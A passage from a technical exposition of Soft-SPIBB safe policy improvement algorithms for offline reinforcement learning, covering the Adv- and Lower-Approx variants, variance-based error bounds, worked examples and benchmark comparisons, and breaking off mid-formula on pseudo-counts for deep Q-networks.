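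This is unavoidable in a process that never ends, where the whole log may be one trajectory. Scholl proposes thinning the returns by keeping the first visit to each pair and keeping a later visit only if γ^h is below a chosen limit, where h is the number of steps since the last kept visit. At γ = 0.95, a limit of 0.1 requires a gap of 45 steps and a limit of 0.01 requires 90. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 requires 230 steps.

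Thinning limits how small e_Q can get. With a gap of 45 steps, a log of 10,000 steps yields at most 223 returns for any pair, however often the pair occurs, so e_Q cannot fall below 0.28 at δ = 0.05 in the problem with 50 states and 4 actions. The remaining returns are only approximately independent, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Cutting each return off after 45 steps would ensure that they share no rewards, but it would introduce a bias of up to a tenth of R_max/(1 − γ).

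Scholl generally advises against thinning because it throws away information, which is scarce in offline learning, and recommends considering it only when one wants to rely on the theorem.

### Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB: a second running account

The simplest algorithm that satisfies the theorem's conditions is a one-step version that ranks actions by Q_MC. Every transfer then moves probability to an action with a higher Monte Carlo estimate, so the resulting policy is advantageous. But one step misses any gain that depends on changing the policy in several states.

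Scholl therefore keeps full policy iteration and adds a condition to every improvement step. The step still maximises the average of the current policy's action values in M̂, within the budget, but the new policy must also be advantageous under Q_MC. This condition always uses the baseline's values, so the guarantee holds after any number of rounds. The baseline always satisfies the condition, so every step has a solution.

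The new condition is linear in the policy, so the exact version (Adv-Exact-Soft-SPIBB) adds only one constraint to the linear program for each state. Scholl and colleagues had the same numerical problems with it as with Exact-Soft-SPIBB and left both out of their experiments.

The greedy version, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, goes through donors and recipients in the same order as Approx-Soft-SPIBB and spends the budget in the same way. It also keeps a credit for each state:

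1. Set the credit to 0.
2. Before each transfer from donor a⁻ to recipient a⁺, compute b = Q_MC(s,a⁺) − Q_MC(s,a⁻).
3. If b is at least 0, choose the amount m⁺ as before.
4. If b is negative, also limit m⁺ to the credit divided by |b|.
5. After the transfer, add b·m⁺ to the credit.

The credit always equals Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))·Q_MC(s,a), because both start at 0 and a transfer of m⁺ changes both by b·m⁺. Step 4 stops the credit from falling below zero, so the policy is advantageous after every transfer. The final credit is the extra term in the sharpened bound.

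A state-action pair that never appears in the log has no Monte Carlo estimate, but none is needed because the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that pair.

Scholl's proof that the new policies also stay within the budget refers back to the mechanism of Approx-Soft-SPIBB. The printed pseudo-code has the same gap, so transfers to a donor's later recipients can exceed the budget. An implementation therefore needs the same correction for the guarantee to hold.

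The algorithm also still needs the acceptance test for new policies. The guarantee still holds with this test because both conditions apply to each state separately, so a policy that combines old choices in some states with new ones in others still meets them.

### What the new condition costs

In the earlier example, fuel settings A and B have baseline action values of 5.7 and 4.75, and the baseline picks each half the time. Suppose the log is so large that all estimates are accurate and the budget permits any change.

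After the first round improves state 2, which B leads to, B is worth 8.55 in the model, so the planner would move all the probability from A to B. But the Monte Carlo estimates still assume that the baseline is followed afterwards, which makes b = 4.75 − 5.7 = −0.95. The credit is therefore 0, and no probability moves. With only two actions, no other action can supply credit, so the probability of B can never rise above 0.5. State 0 ends up worth 7.125, compared with 5.225 under the baseline and 8.55 without the new condition. The algorithm misses 43% of the available gain even though every estimate is correct.

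In return, it gains protection against a wrong model. If B actually leads to state 2 only 10% of the time, as in the earlier variant of this example, always choosing B would reduce the value of state 0 to 5.13, below the baseline's 5.225. With the probability of B held at 0.5, the value is 5.415.

A third action can loosen the restriction. Let setting C be worth 3.8 under both the old and the new policy, and let the baseline choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If all three have equal errors, the greedy method makes two transfers:

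| Donor | Recipient | b | Probability moved | Credit afterwards | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| A | B | −0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |

Moving probability away from C is an improvement even if the agent follows the baseline afterwards, and this improvement offsets the loss, according to the Monte Carlo estimates, from shifting probability from A to B. The final policy has an average value of 7.98 in the model, the highest possible under the new condition.

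The greedy method does not always find the best use of the credit, because it visits each donor only once. Suppose the model's value for C were 6 instead of 3.8, with the same Monte Carlo estimate. A would then be the first donor and could give nothing, because the credit would still be 0. C would then earn a credit of 0.19, but no donor would be left to use it. The resulting probabilities would be 0.4, 0.6 and 0, with an average value of 7.41, although 7.98 is possible. A second pass would recover the difference.

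Chance can also block a change. In the earlier log of four episodes, the planner would move probability from action a to action b, but two episodes that happened to have high returns give a the higher Monte Carlo estimate and prevent the move. Monte Carlo estimates are prone to this because they don't use data from other trajectories about the states that follow.

### An error function that uses the variance

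Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable returns possible. If the returns after some action hardly vary, a few hundred of them should give a much more precise estimate of their mean than e_Q implies. The theorem's proof works with any error function that bounds the Monte Carlo error for all pairs with probability 1 − δ, so Scholl also derives one from Maurer and Pontil's 2009 inequality, which uses the sample variance. Bennett's inequality, an older result, requires the true variance.

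For n independent quantities between 0 and 1, with sample variance v, the inequality gives a margin of

√( 2v·log(2/δ)/n ) + 7·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

To apply it, Scholl rescales the returns from the range between −G_max and G_max and allows for errors in both directions and for all pairs. If σ is the sample standard deviation of the returns divided by G_max, the resulting error function is

e_B(s,a) = σ·√( (2/n)·L ) + 14L/(3(n − 1)), where L = log(4|S||A|/δ).

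The first term resembles e_Q, multiplied by σ. The second term does not depend on the variance. It is large at first but shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. For 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the two functions compare as follows:

| Independent returns | e_Q | e_B, σ = 0.1 | e_B, σ = 0.5 | e_B, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
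| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.049 |

In this problem e_B is looser below 116 returns, even if all the returns are identical. It becomes tighter at 144 returns when σ is 0.1 and at 493 when σ is 0.5. Above a σ of about 0.96 it never becomes tighter, because it uses a slightly larger logarithm. A σ that high requires returns that nearly always lie at one extreme or the other.

e_B also behaves differently at very small counts. With a single return, e_B is infinite and the action keeps its baseline probability, whereas e_Q still lets some probability move onto an action whose only recorded return happened to be high. With e_B, δ and ε are also no longer interchangeable, because a smaller δ enlarges the second term more than the first and so changes the relative weights of actions with different counts.

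One practical obstacle is that e_B contains G_max, which the user may not know. With e_Q, the algorithm can run without knowing G_max, although the user needs it to interpret the guarantee. Scholl discusses three remedies:

- Estimating G_max from the observed returns is simple, but the theorem no longer holds.
- Half the difference between the highest and lowest observed return can never exceed G_max. Using it in e_B can only raise the error, so the guarantee survives and the algorithm becomes more cautious.
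- R_max/(1 − γ) can replace G_max throughout, in the theorem as well. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret but weakens it wherever returns stay well below that limit.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* gives some independent evidence of how conservative this kind of bound can be. Its experiments included a competing method that tests a finished policy on held-out data. An extension of Maurer and Pontil's inequality made that method very conservative, so the paper used Student's t-test instead, even though the failure rate could then in theory exceed the stated limit.

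### Similar conditions and later work

*Multi-Objective SPIBB*, which appeared two months after Scholl submitted the thesis, imposes almost the same advantage condition. The user assigns a weight to each reward signal to combine them into one objective. A policy could raise the weighted total while doing much worse on one signal, so the method requires the new policy to be advantageous for every signal separately. Like Scholl's exact version, it adds these conditions to the linear program for each state.

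But it computes the advantages in M̂. Its guarantee, a loss of at most εV_max/(1 − γ) on each signal, comes directly from the 2019 version of Theorem 1 and so relies on the same faulty use of Hoeffding's inequality. Scholl's correction would also apply here if one replaced the model's values with a Monte Carlo estimate for each signal and extended the union bound to all the signals.

The paper also states that algorithms with a single objective need no such check, because the maximisation guarantees the condition. This is true only in the first round, as the fuel-setting example shows.

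In *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) reuse the soft constraint for problems with too many states to count. Their algorithm, deep-SPIBB, trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict random functions and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty of a state. It then divides this uncertainty by the square root of the baseline's estimated probability for each action, which mimics the 1/√N rule. They state that such estimates do not allow the same guarantees as counts.

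Deep-SPIBB can use one budget during training and another for the final policy. With a training budget of zero, it learns the baseline's action values and then improves the policy once. This resembles the one-step algorithm covered by Scholl's theorem, but the values come from a fitted network rather than from averages of independent returns.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove guarantees for a different setting, in which the program collects new data after each update. They limit the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to a range from 2 − C to C, where C lies between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action with a probability of 0.5 can move to anything between 0.4 and 0.6 in one update, whatever the number of records. Each update's limit is measured from the latest policy, so it does not limit the total change over several updates as a budget measured from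 a fixed baseline would.

Other later work keeps the hard cutoff of SPIBB. *More for Less* (2023) seeks stronger guarantees for it, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and Galesloot and colleagues also build on it. None of this work appears to offer another correction of the soft guarantee.

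## Charging only for added probability: Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB

Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB gets its guarantee by adding a condition to Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Scholl's other new algorithm, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, drops part of the original condition, so it limits how much probability an action may gain but not how much it may lose. It has no safety proof, but it performed best of the SPIBB family in tests.

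### The one-sided constraint

A policy π is lower-constrained, for a baseline π_b, error function e and budget ε, if in every state s

Σ_a e(s,a)·max{0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)} ≤ ε.

The maximum is zero for every action that loses probability, so only increases count toward the limit ε. Moving probability m from action a₁ to action a₂ adds m·e(s,a₂) to the constrained sum, compared with m·(e(s,a₁) + e(s,a₂)) under the two-sided constraint. Every constrained policy is therefore also lower-constrained at the same ε, but not the other way round.

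Scholl took the idea from Π_≤b-SPIBB, which forbids raising the probability of a rarely seen action but allows lowering it. Nadjahi and colleagues recover Π_b-SPIBB from the two-sided constraint by setting the error to infinity for pairs below the cutoff and to ε/2 for all others. With the same error function, the one-sided constraint gives exactly Π_≤b-SPIBB, which the two-sided constraint could not reproduce. A pair below the cutoff can't gain any probability, but it can lose all of it without using any of the budget. The other actions can gain at most 1 in total, which uses at most ε/2, so the budget never restricts them.

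### What changes in the greedy algorithm

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB goes through donors and recipients in the same order as Approx-Soft-SPIBB. Scholl changes three lines of the pseudo-code:

- The donor may give everything it has: m⁻ = π(a⁻|s).
- The recipient may use the whole remaining budget instead of half: m⁺ = min{ m⁻, E/e(s,a⁺) }.
- Each transfer reduces E by m⁺·e(s,a⁺) only.

These changes also remove some defects of the original. Since taking probability from the donor uses no budget, the algorithm now ranks recipients exactly by gain per unit of budget. The printed pseudo-code can't exceed the budget, because it checks every transfer against what remains. Each donor has at most one recipient, because after the first transfer either the donor has no probability left or the budget is used up.

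The algorithm has two remaining weaknesses. When an action gains probability and later loses some of it to another action, the algorithm doesn't restore the budget it used to add that portion. It also still starts every round from the baseline, so it needs the same acceptance test as Approx-Soft-SPIBB.

### The four-action example again

The estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the baseline probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the errors are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. Let ε be 0.4.

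Removing probability is free, and action 3 is a cheap recipient, so the best policy empties actions 1 and 2. That leaves a total of 1 to divide between actions 3 and 4. If action 4 gains x, action 3 gains 0.5 − x, and the cost is

x·1 + (0.5 − x)·0.2 = 0.1 + 0.8x.

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives x = 0.375 and the probabilities (0, 0, 0.425, 0.575). With ε = 0.2, x is 0.125 and the probabilities are (0, 0, 0.675, 0.325).

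The greedy version stops slightly short of this. At ε = 0.4, it uses 0.02 of the budget to move 0.1 of probability from action 1 to action 3, then 0.08 to move 0.4 from action 2 to action 3. It uses the remaining 0.30 to move 0.3 from action 3 to action 4. Action 3 has now lost 0.3 of the probability it gained, and restoring the 0.06 of budget used for that gain would allow another 0.075 to be moved, which is exactly the shortfall.

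| Constraint | ε | Method | Probabilities | Average estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 0.4 | greedy | (0, 0, 0.74, 0.26) | 3.26 |
| Two-sided | 0.4 | exact | (0, 0, 0.65, 0.35) | 3.35 |
| One-sided | 0.2 | greedy | (0, 0, 0.70, 0.30) | 3.30 |
| One-sided | 0.2 | exact | (0, 0, 0.675, 0.325) | 3.325 |
| One-sided | 0.4 | greedy | (0, 0, 0.50, 0.50) | 3.50 |
| One-sided | 0.4 | exact | (0, 0, 0.425, 0.575) | 3.575 |

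The one-sided scores at ε = 0.4 are higher only because half or more of the probability is on action 4, which has few records.

The greedy method also wastes less when the budget is small. It missed the best policy with a two-sided budget of 0.12, but with a one-sided budget of 0.06 it moves all of action 1's probability and half of action 2's to action 3. The average value is then 3.0, the best possible under that constraint.

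### Why the tuned budget was half as large

In the table, the one-sided constraint with ε = 0.2 gives nearly the same policy as the two-sided one with ε = 0.4. Probabilities sum to 1, so the total increase in a state always equals the total decrease. If every action in the state has the same error, the two-sided sum is exactly twice the one-sided sum, and the one-sided constraint with half the ε permits exactly the same policies. When the errors differ, the match is only approximate. In the example's two-sided solution, decreases contribute 0.18 to the sum and increases contribute 0.22, so a one-sided limit of 0.2 is slightly too small to permit that solution.

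The greedy versions match even more closely on the first transfer. Approx-Soft-SPIBB limits the probability the recipient can gain to ε/(2e(s,a⁺)), and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB with half the budget sets the same limit. The only difference is that Approx-Soft-SPIBB also limits the probability the donor can lose to ε/(2e(s,a⁻)).

Scholl and colleagues chose ε for each algorithm by trying a range of values. For Approx-Soft-SPIBB, they chose ε = 2 for Random MDPs and ε = 1 for Wet Chicken, a simulation of a boat that should stay close to a waterfall without going over it. For Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, they chose ε = 1 for Random MDPs and ε = 0.5 for Wet Chicken.

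That is the expected factor of two, but it is weak evidence. Scholl's thesis compares six values of ε, and every value it chooses for a soft algorithm is 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5, so half of 2 is just the next value down. With the variance-based error function e_B, Scholl chose 5 for both algorithms on both benchmarks. He never chose a larger value, so 5 may have been the largest tested, even if the two-sided version would have done better with a higher one. In a small test with neural networks, where Scholl could try only a few settings, the best values were 2 for the two-sided version and 0.2 for the one-sided version.

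### Why free removal is usually cheap

Wrongly removing an action can affect only the probability the baseline gave it, whereas wrongly adding probability to an action can affect nearly all the probability in the state. In a well-visited state, an action is rare in the log because the baseline seldom takes it. If a state has 1,000 visits and the log contains ten records of some fuel setting, the baseline takes that setting about 1% of the time. Even if the setting always succeeds and its replacement succeeds 60% of the time, dropping it lowers the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

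One can also work out how much budget the exemption is worth. If the baseline takes an action with probability p in a state with n visits, the log contains about np records of it. With errors of the form c/√N, removing the action completely would cost, under the two-sided constraint,

p·c/√(np) = c·√(p/n).

Over all the actions in a state, these amounts add up to at most c·√(|A|/n). In the problem with 50 states and 4 actions, c is 3.46 for e_Q at δ = 1. The bound is then 0.22 for a state with 1,000 visits, a small part of a budget of 2. For a state with ten visits it is 2.2, which exceeds the whole budget, so the exemption matters most in states with few visits.

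A second reason, as with Π_≤b-SPIBB, is that a decent baseline's rare actions are often worth dropping. Both reasons depend on the baseline having collected the data. In the grid experiment by Laroche and colleagues, Π_≤b-SPIBB lost its advantage when a uniformly random policy collected the data instead. An action's count also no longer reflects its baseline probability in that case, so an action the baseline takes 90% of the time can have as few records as any other. Free removal can then shift much more probability.

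Laroche and colleagues mention another possible exception, when the new policy collects the next dataset. If that policy gives an action zero probability, the dataset will contain no new records of it, so later training can't correct the removal if it was a mistake.

### A case where it does harm

The dangerous states are those with so few visits that the action counts don't reflect the baseline's action probabilities. Suppose the baseline chooses fuel setting A 60% of the time in some state and setting B 40% of the time. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 30%, so the baseline succeeds 48% of the time. The log contains six visits to this state. A appears twice and fails both times, and B appears four times and succeeds once. The estimated success rates are 0 for A and 0.25 for B, so the algorithm moves probability from the better setting to the worse one.

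With the constant 3.46, the error is 2.45 for A and 1.73 for B. The tuned budgets for Random MDPs lead to these results:

| Method | Moved from A to B | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB, cutoff 10 | 0 | 48% |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε = 2 | 0.41 | 36% |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε = 1 | 0.58 | 31% |

The one-sided version leaves A with a probability of 0.02. A would be better protected if it had more records than B, as the baseline's main action usually does. At these budgets, the limit on adding probability to B would then bind in both versions, and both would move the same amount. The extra harm therefore occurs only if the main action happens to have fewer records than its replacement and those few records are unlucky. With six visits, the probability that A appears twice and fails both times while B succeeds at least once is about 1.7%.

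A more extreme case is a main action that never appears in the log. Suppose the state has only two visits, the baseline chose B both times, and B succeeded once. A's error is then infinite, so the two-sided constraint keeps its probability fixed, but the one-sided constraint still lets it fall. Whether it falls depends on the value the software assigns to an action without records. If that value is 0 and rewards are never negative, A ranks last. With ε = 1, the algorithm then moves 0.41 of probability from A to B, and the success rate falls to 36%. If rewards are penalties, 0 is the best possible value, and A keeps its probability. Freezing unvisited actions at their baseline probability would remove this risk without affecting the rest of the algorithm.

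Such mistakes may barely affect average performance, because the baseline seldom reaches these states. But they count fully under a definition of safety that covers every starting state, and a new policy may reach those states more often than the baseline did.

### Why the safety theorems do not apply

The original Theorem 1 and Scholl's corrected version both have to bound the error in the estimated one-step gain. That estimate can be too high because an action that gains probability is worse than estimated, or because an action that loses probability is better than estimated. The two-sided constraint covers both cases, because the proofs multiply each action's error by the absolute change in its probability. The one-sided constraint covers only the first. In the state with six visits, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB stays within its budget of 1, but the two-sided sum for its policy is 2.4.

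The corrected theorem also requires the policy to be advantageous under the Monte Carlo estimate, and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB doesn't check this. Adding the running credit from Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB would meet that requirement but would not fix the first problem.

Theorem 2 would not cover the algorithm even if Assumption 1 held. Lemma 1 still holds, because it only requires a limit on how far the new policy shifts towards pairs with large errors, which the one-sided constraint provides. But the last part of the theorem's proof multiplies the error bound from Lemma 1 by the absolute policy change, which includes decreases that the one-sided constraint does not count.

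Scholl argues that the relaxation gives up no guarantee because Approx-Soft-SPIBB had none. That is true of the published proofs, but the two-sided version is closer to having a guarantee, since it lacks only the advantage condition.

One can still derive a bound after training by computing the two-sided sum in every state and using the largest in place of ε, provided the policy is advantageous under the Monte Carlo estimate and the returns for each pair are independent. This works because the error bounds in the corrected proof hold for all pairs at once, so they also apply to a policy chosen from the same data. For an action without data, an error of 2 is valid, because an action value and an estimate that both lie between −G_max and G_max differ by at most 2G_max. However, the bound depends on the worst state, so a single state like the one with six visits is enough to make it useless.

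## How the soft algorithms perform in experiments

Only Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB has a valid safety proof, so the evidence for the other soft algorithms comes from tests in simulated tasks. In each of a test's many repetitions, the baseline collects a dataset, every algorithm trains a policy on it, and the experimenters measure each policy's performance in the true process. The usual measure of safety is the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean performance over the worst 1% of repetitions. If it is at least as high as the baseline's performance, fewer than 1% of the trained policies did worse than the baseline.

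The theorems cover every starting state, but the tests on finite processes measure performance only by the value of the initial state. A policy can therefore score well in these tests while doing badly in states it seldom reaches.

### Random MDPs in 2019

Nadjahi and colleagues ran their main test on the Random MDPs benchmark, which generates a new process with 50 states and 4 actions for every repetition. The only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal state, which ends the run. Because the reward is discounted with γ = 0.95, a good policy reaches the goal quickly. The generator puts the goal in the state that is hardest to reach under the optimal policy.

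The experimenters tried nine baseline strengths, from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from random (0) to optimal (1). To build a baseline, the program computes the optimal action values and derives a policy that favours the better actions. It then lowers the probability of the best action in randomly chosen states until performance falls to the target. Before data collection, it adds a second goal that was not used to build the baseline. The experimenters used datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories and ran 100,000 repetitions.

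Because the processes differ, the scores are normalised:

score = (ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)) / (ρ(π*) − ρ(π_b)),

where ρ is performance and π* is the optimal policy. The baseline scores 0 and the optimum scores 1. This scale magnifies losses when the baseline is strong. If the baseline achieves 0.9 and the optimum 1, a policy that achieves 0.8 scores −1.

The main comparison used the strongest baseline (0.9), a budget of ε = 2 for the soft algorithms and a cutoff of 10 for SPIBB. Basic RL and RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) had the two best means but did badly on the 1%-CVaR. RaMDP plans in the estimated model after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from every reward. Approx-Soft-SPIBB had a lower mean than either but was safe, and it beat both hard-cutoff algorithms on both measures. Exact-Soft-SPIBB had a slightly better mean than Approx-Soft-SPIBB but was slightly less safe. Two older approaches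 did poorly throughout: robust planning, which prepares for the worst plausible process, and high-confidence policy improvement, which adopts a new policy only if a statistical lower bound on its performance beats the baseline.

In experiments, the more cautious one-step version of Approx-Soft-SPIBB was no safer than the full version, and it performed worse on large datasets. At the time, Nadjahi and colleagues believed that the one-step version had the stronger guarantee.

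By the stricter measure of the worst 0.1% of repetitions across all nine baselines, Approx-Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was at 0.9 and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. RaMDP was unsafe over a much wider range of strong baselines and small datasets.

Two choices in the experiment favour the soft algorithms. Nadjahi and colleagues write that they added the second goal to show that the soft method is less conservative than SPIBB but still safe, and they had tuned SPIBB's cutoff on processes without it. Scholl gives a more neutral reason for keeping the second goal. The baseline is a degraded version of the optimal policy, so without the second goal, an algorithm that copied the baseline's most frequent action in each state could well find the optimum. When Scholl retuned the cutoff with the second goal included, the best value was still 10, so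 tuning without it probably did little to disadvantage SPIBB.

### Restricting policies or penalising values

Scholl and colleagues divide safe methods into two classes by how they use uncertainty. SPIBB and its soft variants restrict which policies the improvement step may return. RaMDP and similar methods leave the choice of policy free but lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. RaMDP replaces each estimated reward by

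R̂(s,a) − β/√N(s,a),

where β is a weight that the user chooses.

RaMDP's penalty shrinks with the count at the same rate as the error functions e_Q and e_P, but its planner still gives all the probability to whichever action has the highest value. In the earlier example, one state has a thousand records of a fuel setting that succeeds 60% of the time and one record, a success, of a setting that succeeds 30% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.05, RaMDP values the first setting at 0.598 and the second at 0.95. It moves all the probability to the second, so the success rate falls to 30%, compared with 43% under the soft rule with ε = 2 and e_Q. With β above 0.41, RaMDP would put all the probability on the first setting.

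Methods that restrict policy change also have an advantage on small datasets. With almost no data, SPIBB and the soft algorithms return nearly the baseline policy. RaMDP's formula does not contain the baseline, so with little data its policy depends on which penalised estimate happens to be highest. On large datasets, penalising methods have the advantage because they can switch completely to an action that looks clearly better, while a restricting method still keeps some probability on the baseline's choices wherever counts are low.

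Scholl and colleagues tested two more penalising methods. DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) estimates the variance of each action value from the errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities. It then subtracts ξ standard deviations from the value, where ξ is a parameter. To save time, it ignores correlations between the errors of different state-action pairs. The original version sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the data, so they gave such actions a probability of 0 wherever possible, which improved the results a lot. They created the other method, R-MIN, by inverting an exploration algorithm called R-MAX. R-MIN assigns the worst value that any policy could have to every state-action pair with at most a set number of records. If all the actions in a state are that rare, they have the same value and R-MIN has no basis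 for choosing among them.

### The 2022 tests

Scholl and colleagues ran each algorithm 10,000 times on Random MDPs, with the baseline at 0.9, and 10,000 times on Wet Chicken, a simulation of a boat on a river of 5 × 5 squares that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, up to 4 per step, but a boat that goes over starts again at the far end. The boat can drift, paddle back at half or full strength, or move one lane left or right. The stream is faster towards one bank and the turbulence stronger towards the other. In the middle lane, the stream carries the boat 1.2 squares per step, and turbulence adds or subtracts up to 2.3.

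The baseline here is a rule of thumb that uses no knowledge of the optimal policy. It steers for the central square and paddles back at full strength once there, except that it picks a random action 10% of the time. Its performance is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for uniformly random choice and 43.1 for the optimal policy. That is about 40% of the way from random to optimal, which leaves far more room for improvement than the strong baseline on Random MDPs does.

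Good policies are also rarer in Wet Chicken than in Random MDPs. Scholl drew a million deterministic policies for Wet Chicken at random, and most scored low, well below the baseline's rule. On a typical Random MDP, the scores were spread symmetrically, so high scores were as common as low ones. Wet Chicken is therefore closer to what Buckman and colleagues expect in most real tasks, where a policy chosen because its value was overestimated is probably bad.

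The overall results were as follows:

| Measure | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean | RaMDP and DUIPI, from 50 trajectories | RaMDP |
| Best 1%-CVaR | Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on small datasets, DUIPI from 100 trajectories | Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB |
| Worst 1%-CVaR | Basic RL | Basic RL |

Among the methods that restrict policies, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB came first on both benchmarks and both measures. Approx-Soft-SPIBB came second, narrowly ahead of Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, and the two hard-cutoff algorithms came last. On Random MDPs, Π_≤b-SPIBB had a better 1%-CVaR than Π_b-SPIBB. For both the soft and hard-cutoff algorithms, the version that lets probability fall freely did better than the one that also limits decreases, although neither of these freer versions has a safety proof.

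The gap between Approx-Soft-SPIBB and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is too small to tell which performs better. Scholl ranks Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB higher on the 1%-CVaR in Wet Chicken, whereas Scholl and colleagues put Approx-Soft-SPIBB slightly ahead. The 1%-CVaR has a standard error of up to 0.2 for nearly all the restricting methods on this benchmark. The advantage condition makes little difference to performance here, although it blocked 43% of the available gain in the example with two fuel settings.

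DUIPI's results differed so much between the two benchmarks that its performance on a new task would be hard to predict. On Random MDPs, it was unsafe with fewer than 100 trajectories, but with more data it overtook every other algorithm on the 1%-CVaR. On Wet Chicken, its mean performance was among the worst, which Scholl and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating the variance in a more complex environment.

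On Random MDPs, RaMDP, DUIPI and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB all had higher mean performance than Basic RL, and on Wet Chicken nearly every method did. Allowing for uncertainty thus improves average results as well as the worst ones, presumably because Basic RL often picks actions whose estimated values are too high by chance.

The one-step soft version was the only algorithm in the SPIBB family whose 1%-CVaR never rose above the baseline on Random MDPs. This result is worse than in 2019, but Scholl's one-step version ranks actions by the noisier Monte Carlo estimate, and a single improvement step leaves no chance to correct a bad ranking. Scholl also tried the variance-based error function e_B in all the soft algorithms. With tuned budgets, e_B did not clearly improve results on Random MDPs, and the original e_Q did better overall on Wet Chicken.

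### How much the tuning matters

The experimenters chose each algorithm's setting on the same benchmark used for the comparison, by training policies with several settings and measuring them in the true process. An operator who has only a log cannot do this, because offline learning is meant to avoid trying out new policies. The published scores therefore show what each method can achieve when someone already knows a good setting.

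Sensitivity to the setting matters all the more for this reason, and here the soft budget does well. Nadjahi and colleagues found that the performance of Approx-Soft-SPIBB changed smoothly with ε, with the best values between 0.5 and 2. RaMDP had a threshold instead: once β reached 0.0035, the policy stopped trying to reach the goal. (By the formula above, so small a weight could lower a value by at most 0.07 if every pair has been visited, and Scholl and colleagues later chose 0.05 on the same benchmark. The two implementations probably scale the penalty differently.)

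The settings chosen in 2022 also show how well a value carries over to a new task:

| Method | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP, β | 0.05 | 2 | 40 |
| DUIPI, ξ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, ε | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both hard-cutoff algorithms, N_∧ | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |

RaMDP's weight β is in units of reward, so it has to change with the task: a return on Random MDPs is at most 1, and a return on Wet Chicken can reach 80. The budget ε is not in units of reward. If all rewards were ten times larger, the greedy algorithm would rank the actions in the same order and move the same amounts of probability. Two benchmarks are too few to show what ε would suit a third, but a guess at ε is likely to be closer than a guess at β.

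The tuned parameter values provide little or no guarantee. DUIPI's ξ = 0.1 subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation from the estimated value. If values are normally distributed, as DUIPI assumes, the true value would exceed the result only 54% of the time. The soft algorithms use δ = 1, which gives no meaningful bound. These results therefore don't show how the algorithms perform with settings that do give one.

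The sources give different budgets for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on Random MDPs. In the main text of the thesis, Scholl rejects 2 and 5 as too risky with 10 or 20 trajectories and chooses 1, but the appendix and the later paper both list 2. If the published curves used 2, they may understate how safe the algorithm can be on the smallest datasets.

The 2022 tests are also not fully independent of the 2019 tests, because Scholl copied much of the code for Basic RL, RaMDP and the SPIBB family from Nadjahi and colleagues' software, or checked new code against it. This makes the comparison fair to the older algorithms, but an error in the shared code would affect both sets of results.

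Both benchmarks are tiny by industrial standards. A turbine with ten sensors, each reduced to five levels, would have almost ten million states, most of which would never appear in a log. A restricting method would then copy the baseline nearly everywhere. The Random MDPs benchmark is also limited because each repetition uses a different process. A good 1%-CVaR there means that failures are rare across the generated processes as a whole, whereas a guarantee has to hold for each process separately. An algorithm could fail often on an unusual kind of process without much effect on the result.

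### Neural networks and the helicopter task

When states are continuous, such as exact positions and speeds, hardly any state occurs twice and counting visits is useless. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore combined the greedy soft rule with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a state and predicts the value of each action. For every recorded transition from s_j to s′_j with reward r_j, training moves the prediction for the recorded action towards the target

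y_j = r_j + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′_j)·Q(s′_j,a′).

Q is the network's current estimate. The greedy soft step computes the policy π in state s′_j from those estimates, the baseline's probabilities and the error function. In a finite process with exact counts, this procedure goes through the same policies as planning in the estimated model.

An ordinary DQN uses the highest Q(s′_j,a′) in place of the sum. Suppose the network overestimates an action's value by 5, the log contains no similar examples, and the baseline takes the action 2% of the time. If that action has the highest estimate, the ordinary target can be too high by almost 5. Under the soft rule, the action keeps its probability of 2%, so the error raises the target by less than 0.1. Offline training collects no new observations to correct such an error, which spreads to earlier states through the targets.

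In place of counts, Nadjahi and colleagues used a pseudo-count, which adds up the nearby records of the same action:

Ñ(s,a) = Σ_j max(0, 1 − 5·d(s,s_j)),

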